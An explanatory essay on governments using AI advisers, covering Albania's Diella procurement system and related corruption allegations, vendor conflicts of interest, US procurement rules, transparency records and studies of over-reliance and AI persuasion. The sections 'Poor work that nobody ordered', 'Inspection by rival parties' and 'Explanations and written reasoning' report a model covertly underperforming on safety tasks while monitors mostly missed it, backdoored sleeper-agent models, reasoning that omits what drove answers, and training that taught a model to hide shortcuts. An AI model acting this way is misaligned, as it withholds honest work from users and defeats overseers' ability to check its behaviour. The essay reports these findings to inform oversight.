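In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. They suspected that the winners of 12 tenders, mainly for server maintenance, had been chosen in advance, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. The prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him withdraw appeals against the agency's tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises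 an investigation by a network of journalists, reports that assets worth more than €40 million were ordered seized.

These are still allegations. Prosecutors had indicted nobody by August 2026, and the tenders under suspicion didn't include Diella's development. The investigation has since widened. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports the arrest of a businessman in late August and house arrest for a former intelligence chief. The High Court eased the conditions on Karçanaj after her lawyers appealed, but she must still report to the police twice a month and can't leave the country. She was still under investigation on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

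The government is still pursuing the idea. That same day, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video (24 Orë, *Më pak burokraci*). A week earlier, Rama had said that Albania aimed to have AI handle all public procurement (24 Orë, *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*). The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August it hadn't fully explained how the system would oversee tenders.

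Even if everyone accused turns out to be innocent, the promise of incorruptibility has a weakness. An AI system has no use for a bribe, but people still decide what it should reward. Suppose two companies bid to maintain some servers, and an AI system scores each bid out of 100 for price and for quality:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price score | 100 | 70 |
| Quality score | 60 | 95 |
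| Total if price counts for 70% | 88 | 77.5 |
| Total if price counts for 40% | 76 | 85 |

An official who wanted company B to win would only have to cut the weight given to price from 70 percent to 40. The system would then score both bids correctly and choose B. The official could also write a requirement that only B could meet. Either step would look like an ordinary judgement about what the government needed, and an audit of the system's scoring would find nothing wrong.

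Rival bidders are often best placed to notice a rigged tender, because they know the market and lose money from the rigging. If the kidnapping allegation in Albania is true, someone there saw appeals as a serious obstacle. A government that wants clean tenders would therefore do well to protect the right to appeal to a person outside the agency, whether officials or an AI system scored the bids.

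### Companies that advise on their own regulation

Most governments don't build their own models, so a company decides how their adviser behaves. This matters most when the company has a stake in the answer. Suppose a ministry asks a chatbot how to regulate AI developers. The chatbot's maker could instruct it to favour light rules, though a leak would be very embarrassing. A slant could also arise without instruction. The staff who judge answers during training may share their employer's views on regulation, and the model may have learned from hundreds of articles that the company helped to place.

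Such a slant is hard to spot because a company can gain from strict rules. Suppose the chatbot recommends that every developer pay for an independent audit costing €20 million a year. If its maker has €50 billion in annual revenue, the audit would take 0.04 percent of that, while a rival with €40 million would lose half its revenue. The rule might still be a good one, but officials can't infer from its strictness that the advice was disinterested.

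One way to test for favouritism is to ask two companies' chatbots how strictly the government should regulate each company, from 0 to 10. Suppose company A's chatbot answers 5 for A and 6 for B, while company B's chatbot answers 7 for A and 5 for B. Each chatbot then recommends lighter regulation for its own maker than the rival chatbot does, by 2 points for A and 1 point for B. The test wouldn't show whether the chatbots were too kind to their makers or too harsh on their makers' competitors, but either would be a reason for caution.

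Human committees usually deal with a conflict of interest by having the member declare it and leave the room. A ministry can do the same with a chatbot by switching to a competitor's. This works well for questions about one company, such as whether to approve a merger, but badly for questions on which AI companies agree. Nearly all of them would benefit, for example, from cheap electricity for data centres and from copyright law that lets them train on books without paying. On such questions a ministry should probably rely mainly on people who don't work for the industry, and treat any company's chatbot like a well-informed lobbyist.

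A company may also gain from making its chatbot agreeable, because a ministry that dislikes its adviser's answers can switch suppliers when the contract ends. Claude's agreeable answers to Sanders, and to the user posing as Trump, show how agreeableness could affect advice on any subject.

### What a government can make a company do

The United States government has more influence than any other customer, since many of the strongest models come from American companies. In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy language models only if they follow two principles. Models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, meaning developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

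In December 2025, the White House budget office issued procurement rules that require agencies to write the principles into their contracts, obtain documents about how a model works and what it is meant for, and give users a way to report bad answers. Under the order, an agency that cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms can make the supplier pay for removing the model.

Much of this is sensible. An official adviser ought to be truthful and nonpartisan, and the order lets companies comply by disclosing their instructions without handing over the model. The problem is that the administration judges whether a model is neutral. The order's main example of ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", a cause of the left, and it gives no example from the right. A Democratic president could keep the same wording, change the example and press the same companies in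 the opposite direction.

These rules cover only what the federal government buys. But a company might find it simpler to adjust the model it sells to everyone than to maintain a separate one for federal agencies. State governments, opposition politicians and foreign ministries would then get different advice because of a contract they had no part in.

Governments can do more than set terms. In February 2026, during the dispute over military and surveillance uses of Anthropic's models, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June order had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government early access to new models and disclaimed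 any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

No one has shown that either action was a response to policy advice. But people who relied on the two Anthropic models lost access to them for 19 days because of a dispute between a company and a government. The government could use the same power against a model whose advice embarrassed it. Even if it never did, a company that feared losing its best products for three weeks might quietly make its chatbot more careful about criticising the president.

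A ministry outside the United States has more reason to worry about who controls the system than an American agency does. Its country's citizens can't vote out the American government, and it can't easily challenge an export control in court. During a trade dispute with the United States, it might have to ask for advice from a system that its opponent could withdraw.

### Poor work that nobody ordered

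An adviser can also fail its users without being told to. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had underperformed on some research tasks without disclosing it. The model did better on similar tasks when the company described their purpose differently. The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts about the work that appeared in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

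The finding shows that a model can be better at a task than its work suggests, and that its maker may not notice at first. The tasks were in AI safety research, so it doesn't show that models do poor work on tax or health policy. OpenAI could detect the underperformance because it could grade the results. But if a ministry asked for the best case for and against a bill, and got a strong argument for it and a mediocre one against it, it might reasonably conclude that the case against the bill was weak.

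A ministry could run a similar comparison on questions with checkable answers. It could ask the system 200 times for the cost of the same tax cut, attributing the tax cut to the government in half of the requests and to the opposition in the other half, and compare the number of mistakes. Comparing the quality of arguments this way would be much harder.

OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The British civil service has a similar procedure. When the head of a department thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value for money, they can ask for a written instruction. The minister can still go ahead, but the instruction goes to the public auditor. An AI adviser that openly declined part of a task, or flagged an objection to it, would also leave the decision to the minister, whereas one that quietly did the work badly would be making part of the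 decision itself.

### Inspection by rival parties

Shulman's main remedy for hidden bias is to have people with opposed interests check the same system. Joint checking helped governments accept the RAINS model, and parties could check an AI adviser in a similar way. Each party would appoint technical staff, who would see the system's instructions, list of sources and change records. Each would also write test questions on which it expected the system to be unfair, and the parties would agree how to score the answers before anyone saw them.

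An inspection of this kind would probably have caught the line about Musk and Trump in Grok's instructions. A slant inside the model itself is harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. If a similar hidden behaviour affected one policy question in 100,000, inspectors who asked 10,000 random questions would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. Looking inside the model, as Shulman suggests, would work better, but in 2026 such methods still couldn't give a complete account of how a model works.

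Rival parties also share some interests. Two large parties might both accept an adviser that was biased toward the existing voting system or toward generous public funding for large parties. For anyone to object, the inspectors would have to include small parties, courts or universities.

Requiring the parties to agree on a verdict would be a mistake, because either could then block an adviser that it expected to hurt it. The US Federal Election Commission, for example, often deadlocks because no party can hold more than three of its six seats and most important decisions need four votes. Letting each party publish its own findings would be safer. If one called the adviser biased, outsiders could check the test questions to see whether the complaint was fair.

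### Public models

A government can avoid depending on companies by paying for a model of its own. Switzerland has come closest. In 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are open to anyone. Nobody needs a company's permission to use it, and researchers can search the data for sources of bias. But it was well behind the strongest commercial models when it came out, and keeping up with them would cost far more than most governments are likely to spend.

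Public ownership also replaces one interested party with another. Argentina's price index was state-run, which made it easier for the government to tamper with it. A publicly owned model would need protection from ministers much like the British budget office has, including a board that ministers couldn't dismiss on their own and funding set for several years.

A cheaper option is to download a model that a company has released for anyone to run. Nobody abroad can then withdraw the ministry's copy, but the builder's influence remains in the model. The best of these models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A ministry could use one to check the sums in a budget without much worry, but it should be more careful about asking for advice on relations with Taiwan.

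### Several advisers and their shared mistakes

A ministry can also put the same question to several advisers from different suppliers. If one company has slanted its model, the others may give different answers, and officials will know where to look more closely. If a supplier withdraws its model or raises its price, the ministry has others to use.

Consulting several advisers improves accuracy less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a ministry asks five advisers a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each adviser's mistakes come from something they all share, such as a flawed set of economic statistics. All five will then be wrong together on 10 percent of questions, and on the rest their mistakes will be independent.

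| | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority of five is right | 94% | 89% |
| All five are right when they agree | 99.9% | 83% |

Taking a majority still helps when advisers share mistakes, but unanimity becomes a poor guide to whether they are right. A minister who heard the same answer from five advisers would probably feel almost certain of it, but the answer would be wrong about one time in six. Adding advisers wouldn't help much, because the shared mistakes would remain and the majority could never be right more than 90 percent of the time.

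Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Today's models are much better and make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but they could well share the mistakes that remain.

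To reduce this problem, a ministry could choose advisers for their differences as well as their accuracy. One might rely on official statistics and another on prices collected from shops, as Cavallo did in Argentina. The ministry could also ask one adviser to look for errors in another's reasoning, which may expose a weak assumption that a vote would hide.

Having several advisers also makes it easier for a ministry to keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. Preventing this would require choosing the panel before asking and keeping every answer. Parliament or an auditor should probably choose the panel, since five agreeable advisers picked by a minister would be little more independent than one.

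Several AI advisers can be under the same government's control, just as they can make the same mistake. A government that consulted five chatbots from five American companies would still be exposed to decisions made in Washington, which in June 2026 restricted models from two such companies within weeks. To protect itself, it would need at least one adviser outside American control, even if that adviser was somewhat less accurate. It would also need to keep some economists and lawyers who could still make their own estimates. They would be slower than the AI systems and often less accurate, but more likely to notice an error that all the systems had made.

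## Which kinds of transparency help

A ministry's economists and lawyers can catch an AI adviser's errors only if they can see how the advice came about. The same is true of journalists, opposition parties and the people a decision affects. Governments often promise "transparency" about AI, but the word covers several kinds of disclosure, some much more useful to outsiders than others.

### Five things a government can disclose

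Suppose a health ministry consults an AI adviser about the emergency department of a small rural hospital, and then closes the department. It could disclose any of five things:

| What the ministry discloses | Who could check it | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| That it used AI | Auditors, and colleagues who can see its accounts | Whether there is anything more to ask for |
| The question and instructions | Anyone who can use the same system | Whether the ministry asked if it should close the department, or asked for reasons to close it |
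| The sources | Doctors, statisticians and local residents | Whether the adviser had figures on ambulance times as well as on costs |
| The reasoning | Experts on emergency care | Whether the argument holds up |
| The model | A few specialists with a lot of computing power | Whether the same question produces the same answer again, and whether the model has a hidden slant |

People who live near the hospital would probably learn most from seeing the ministry's question and the sources. They need no technical skill to notice that the ministry never asked how long an ambulance takes to reach the next town.

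### Labels and registers

Several proposed laws would require a label on text written by AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested whether such a label makes policy arguments less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

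The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. The AI label changed the effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the messages' influence.

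The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, so a label might matter more for abortion or immigration. DiGiuseppe and Robison did find that ChatGPT was less persuasive after people read that it favoured their opponents. But someone who sees only an AI label has to guess whether it is a reason for doubt. AlgorithmWatch asks what readers are supposed to do with such labels, and thinks that telling them to "be aware" doesn't protect them. Labels are more useful to journalists and members of parliament, who need to know that a prompt exists before they can request it.

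Official registers do a similar job for whole systems. Britain publishes Algorithmic Transparency Records, Germany has a "marketplace of AI opportunities", and Switzerland has a database of projects. AlgorithmWatch found these helpful for learning which tools governments had built or bought, but much less helpful for learning how the tools influenced decisions. Registers of tools also can't show what individual officials ask chatbots like ChatGPT.

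Registers also depend on departments to fill them in. Britain made its records compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but had published only 33 by January 2025. Swiss newspapers have written repeatedly about GovGPT, the government's chatbot, yet AlgorithmWatch found no mention of it on government websites.

### How officials' chatbot use becomes public

In January 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in an interview that he often used ChatGPT. Somebody then requested his full chat history under freedom of information law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the department withheld it. *New Scientist* had more success with a narrower request and in March published some of the questions Kyle had asked.

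The list contained only seven questions. Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT what "digital inclusion" meant, which podcasts he should appear on, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, ChatGPT's reasons for the slow adoption included a lack of government support, which was Kyle's own responsibility. The government said that ChatGPT didn't replace the advice he got from officials. That may well be true, but nobody could confirm it from the questions and answers, which didn't show what Kyle did next. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, Willison (2025) wished that the magazine had released the raw records as well as its highlights. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

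Germany's digital ministry answered a similar request from AlgorithmWatch by saying that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Yet Wildberger had spoken of using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. The two statements conflict unless he did so only outside his work as minister.

The public sometimes learns by chance that a government is using AI. In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked how to make it "a little more emotive", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*. Downing Street replied that Burnham wrote most of his own speeches and that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft. None of ChatGPT's suggestions were used in the speech, according to New Vision's *UK govt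 says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026). This use of AI was harmless, and it made the news mainly because it looked like a secret. If the government had routinely disclosed such uses, it would have had little to explain.

American reporters have learned more through state public records laws. *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026) describes what they found in two cities in Washington state. Bellingham's mayor had sent the state a letter asking for money for a Native American tribe, and half of the letter came word for word from ChatGPT. The records also led to allegations that officials had used prompts to rig a tender. But Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chatbot conversations, and no American court had yet published a ruling on whether public records laws cover them.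 *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) reports that two leading House Democrats were asking for records of the president's own AI use.

### The question and the instructions

The instructions given to an AI can matter more than the fact that AI produced the advice. In summer 2025, staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool would read all of HUD's regulations and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and HUD staff would make the final decision.

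According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, staff were instructed in one document that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". They had to give written reasons for keeping a rule, but not for accepting its deletion. An announcement saying only that HUD used AI and that people made every decision would have been accurate but would have left out this default. It isn't clear whether HUD has repealed any rule because of the tool, and its official inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

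Small details in a prompt can also change the answer. AlgorithmWatch asked chatbots to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. In one example, the argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, but 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The score was lower because the chatbot treated the second attribution as implausible. Many people would reason the other way and take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. A minister who saw only the 0.58 would not know that it depended on a name. Anyone with the full prompt could change the name and run it again.

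Outsiders can do this only if somebody keeps the prompts. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) states that using AI doesn't in itself create a federal record. Prompts are likely to count as records if an agency saves them in its own system and staff share them or use them for official purposes. Conversations stored on a company's servers don't necessarily count. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies also needn't keep material that served only an official's "personal convenience", including unused query results.

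The exception for unused results spares agencies from archiving every typing error, but it can also hide selective querying. Suppose an official asks a chatbot four times, in different wordings, whether to cut a grant. Three of the answers are "no", and the official pastes only the fourth into a memo. The memo is a federal record, but the three unused answers, which are the only evidence of selective querying, probably aren't. *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

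Britain's rules are stricter on paper. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, published guidance on AI, announced in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). The guidance is mainly meant to help public bodies handle requests that members of the public wrote with chatbots, but the ICO also states that the law covers both the prompts and the answers when staff use AI for work. If the tool stores old conversations, the public body must search them. Exemptions can still apply, so a requester may learn that a prompt exists without getting to read it.

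### The sources

A list of sources lets readers notice what is missing. A government can publicise an AI system while keeping its approved sources secret, as the Emirates did with its Cabinet adviser. Herndon and colleagues could correct the famous figure on public debt only after they obtained the original spreadsheet, because the published paper did not show that five countries were missing from an average.

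AI makes this harder because "the sources" can mean three things: the documents a system cites, the documents it was able to search, and the text it learned from in training. Readers can look up a citation, which is worth doing given how many false legal references *GovChat* found. But checking citations wouldn't reveal that the health ministry had given its adviser hospital accounts and no ambulance records. To find that out, residents would need a list of everything the adviser could search. Hardly anyone could usefully inspect the training text, which runs to trillions of words, and most companies don't publish it.

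### Explanations and written reasoning

Explanations seem to make people trust an algorithm's decisions more. In a 2023 study, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in the Netherlands with two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Participants trusted a decision more when they got a reason for it, whereas learning that experts could inspect the algorithm had less effect. The results differed between the two cases, so a ministry couldn't rely on an explanation to gain people's trust.

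More explanation isn't always better. In an experiment René Kizilcec reported in 2016, an algorithm adjusted the grades of 103 students on an online course. Those who got lower grades than they expected lost trust in the system, unless they read a short explanation of how it worked. When Kizilcec also showed students the detailed scores behind their grades, the explanation no longer helped.

People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In a small 2019 experiment, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some participants empty explanations, which sounded like reasons but contained no information. These participants trusted the system about as much as those given real explanations. So a ministry that measured its success by public trust could appear to succeed even if nobody could use its explanations to find mistakes.

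Chatbots make this problem worse because they can explain anything fluently. Today's strongest models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text just as it generates the answer, and the text can leave out what determined the answer, even though readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

An AI system's explanation of its answer can leave out what led to that answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C, and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. One of Anthropic's own models mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, it usually gave other reasons. Similarly, an AI adviser might recommend closing a hospital's emergency department because the prompt came from a minister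 known to want it closed, but give staffing as the reason.

Training can widen this gap by accident. In October 2026 Google reported, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. The model then wrote openly about its shortcuts much less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. The penalty seems to have taught the model to leave evidence of shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

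Governments could easily make the same mistake through deliberate policy. Suppose a procurement rule required an AI adviser's reasoning to be free of partisan considerations, and the supplier trained its model until none appeared in the text. An inspector who read the reasoning couldn't tell whether the model had stopped being influenced by the user's party or had only stopped mentioning it.

Written reasoning is still worth publishing. OpenAI found the ethical doubts behind its model's poor work by reading the model's reasoning. People can also check an argument on its merits, whatever produced it. If the adviser wrote that ambulances could reach the next hospital in 12 minutes, a paramedic could say whether that was true. To find out what drove the recommendation, though, inspectors would do better to change one detail of the prompt at a time and see which changes alter the answer.

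### The Imperial College model

Publishing a whole model allows the most thorough checks, and an episode from the pandemic shows both the benefits and the drawbacks. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow its spread. Britain went into lockdown a week later. The team hadn't published the code behind the estimate. Ferguson said on Twitter that he had written the code, thousands of undocumented lines, more than 13 years earlier to model influenza.

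In late April the team released a version of the code that outside software engineers had helped tidy. Critics of lockdown attacked it almost immediately. An anonymous reviewer on the website Lockdown Sceptics pointed out that the program could give different results from identical settings, and suggested defunding all academic epidemiology. *The Daily Telegraph* quoted a software executive who called the code a "buggy mess".

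The reviewer had found a real fault, because a program that can't repeat its own results is hard to test. But the fault made little difference to the forecast, because the model simulates chance events, such as who meets whom, and its users average the results of many runs anyway. Stephen Eglen, a scientist at Cambridge who had no part in the work, ran the released code that spring and got results close to the published ones.

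Eglen's check showed that the code produced the team's numbers, but not that its assumptions about the virus were right. A later study by Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues (2021) was more informative about those assumptions. They ran the model thousands of times with different inputs and found that three of its 940 parameters could account for up to two-thirds of the variation in the results. One of the three was how well social distancing worked, which nobody knew in March 2020. Ministers could have used this information when deciding on the lockdown, but it came much too late.

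Releasing the code gave opponents of lockdown something to quote, and few people who read about the "buggy mess" will have heard of Eglen. But the earlier secrecy had also done damage, because it let critics suggest that the team had something to hide. If the code had been public before the pandemic, other scientists could have fixed the fault and tested the assumptions before anyone had a political reason to exaggerate the problems.

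An AI model is harder to check in this way. Ferguson's code was messy, but a programmer could read it line by line. A language model is billions of numbers, and specialists can interpret only parts of what they do. Most governments also use commercial models, which the companies won't publish. A ministry could get some of the same benefit by requiring its supplier to keep each version available for several years. Auditors could then put the ministry's exact question to the same version, and try other wordings, without seeing the numbers inside.

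### When a committee's papers become public

At the start of 2020, the British government didn't publish the minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the committee that advised ministers during the pandemic, or the names of the scientists who attended. In April *The Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had been at its meetings. Outsiders couldn't tell whether he had influenced the advice or only listened. In early May David King, a former government chief scientist, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which broadcast its meetings. The government published most of the SAGE scientists' names the same day and the committee's minutes at the end of the month.

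Publication soon had political effects. The public learned of SAGE's September advice to consider a short lockdown when the minutes came out on 12 October. The next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for one, citing the scientists. Johnson could still refuse, and did for another two and a half weeks, but he could no longer suggest that he was simply following the science, because it was clear from the minutes that the decision was his.

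The US Federal Reserve offers better evidence of how publication affects discussion. Its interest-rate committee taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Staff had also kept transcripts since the 1970s, but most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. The transcripts' existence became public in 1993, and under pressure from Congress the committee agreed to publish each meeting's transcript after five years, including those from past meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said when they knew people would.

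Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, after the change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyse the topics in each member's remarks, focusing on newer members, who had the most reason to worry about their reputations. Once transcripts were public, these members came better prepared, covered more topics and cited more figures when they discussed the economy. But they took less part in the debate over what to do. Hansen and colleagues also measured how much other speakers took up each member's topics, and concluded that the gain in discipline outweighed the loss from conformity.

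Greenspan's growing reputation in the 1990s could also have discouraged dissent. Comparing newer members with more experienced ones partly controls for this, since both groups attended the same meetings under the same chairman. The overall verdict is less certain, because a member can have a lot of influence on a discussion even when everyone is too cautious to speak freely.

### The case for some confidential advice

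Publishing a chatbot's answers won't pressure it into agreeing with the chairman, because it has no career to protect. But publication could deter the officials who ask the questions, because they do have careers to protect. An official who expected every prompt to become public might avoid questions like Kyle's about what a technical term means, and so remain uninformed. A minister might also avoid asking for the strongest objections to the government's own bill, because the opposition could print the answer on leaflets. That would be a serious loss, since it is one of the most useful things to ask an AI adviser. Officials could also move their questions to their personal phones, where nobody keeps a record.

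American law protects this kind of candour through the *deliberative process privilege*, which lets agencies withhold discussions from before a decision. HUD used it to withhold more than 100 documents, including prompts, about its use of AI to find regulations to change or remove. Lauren Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, describes this as a new use of the privilege. She says agencies already abuse it so often that people call it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. She warns that agencies could use it to hide almost any policy, since AI may soon have some part in nearly all of them.

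Federal agencies appear to release little about their use of AI. Democracy Forward, which often sues the Trump administration, reports in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* that it has sent dozens of requests for AI records to more than fifteen agencies and is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them. It has also sued HUD and the State Department, according to its *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used*.

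The argument that confidentiality protects candour is much stronger for some records than for others. An official's tentative questions reveal what the official was thinking, so there is a fair case for keeping them confidential for a while. HUD's standing instructions to treat deletion as the default were closer to a policy than to tentative thoughts, and the people who depended on those housing rules had good reason to see the instructions before the department acted. Some subjects, such as a military operation or a tax change that investors could exploit, also need secrecy whoever gives the advice.

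One reasonable rule would require a minister who cites an AI system's advice in public to immediately publish the full answer, the instructions given to the system, the sources and every other answer to the same question. The minister has already given up confidentiality by citing the advice, and the other answers would show whether the minister had asked repeatedly and picked a favourable one. Private questions could go immediately to an independent auditor, who would check that the ministry was keeping complete records, and could be made public later.

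The length of the delay before publication matters a lot. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay protects its members well, but few elected governments go that long without an election. SAGE's September minutes came out after three weeks, while Johnson still had time to change his mind.

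## Stated uncertainty and the problem of over-reliance

People who can read everything an adviser told a minister still have to decide how much of it to believe. Over-reliance means following advice more often than its accuracy warrants, so even someone who always follows it may not be over-relying on it. Suppose an official working alone gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and an AI adviser gets 90 percent right. The official should then accept every answer, unless they can tell which ones are wrong. But they can know the adviser is more accurate only if someone has measured its accuracy on similar questions, and people seem to trust AI advisers well before anyone has done that.

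### Advice from an AI that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let students learn about an AI adviser by using it. In one experiment, each student answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the AI and answered those again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued with every student against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Half the groups also learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

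| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, so students apparently didn't learn from the conversations that the bad adviser had been wrong every time. Feedback protected them from it, but also seems to have made them more vulnerable to a mistake by the good adviser, since two-thirds of those who had seen it get four answers right then gave up a correct answer on its advice.

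Students who were unsure to begin with had even less protection. In an experiment that used such questions and gave no feedback, the adviser persuaded about 90 percent of unsure students, whatever its record. In another experiment, which gave feedback, the fifth conversation raised students' average confidence in their answer from 21 to 76 percent, while the share of correct answers fell from 51 to 47 percent. AI advisers also persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83 percent versus 65 percent), though the human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts.

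The AI in these experiments was told to mislead people when its assigned answer was wrong, so the results don't show how often real advisers mislead people. They matter for government mainly because of what they show about feedback. A student can learn the answer to a physics puzzle within minutes, but a ministry rarely gets such clear feedback on a law.

### More claims than anyone can check

Chatbots may be persuasive partly because they can make many points quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people to try to change strangers' minds about British policies in a text chat, and gave AI systems the same task. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

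| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect on listeners very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

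This is a reason to doubt that ministers will notice when an adviser has its facts wrong. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little, reducing the AI's lead from 7.0 points to 5.4. When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minister may already have signed a bill by then.

A ministry could protect itself with little effort by asking for one page of advice instead of ten. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show how much a page limit alone would achieve. But a short memo contains few enough claims for an official to check them all.

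### Following advice one already agrees with

Officials can also ignore advice that they ought to follow. Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs. In the extreme case, the official who is right 70 percent of the time accepts only the answers they already agree with, so the advice changes none of their decisions and they are still right 70 percent of the time.

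If the official and the adviser make mistakes independently, they will disagree on 34 percent of questions, and the adviser will be right on about four-fifths of those. The official therefore ignores the adviser when its advice would be most useful, and may still feel that an accurate system has confirmed their judgement.

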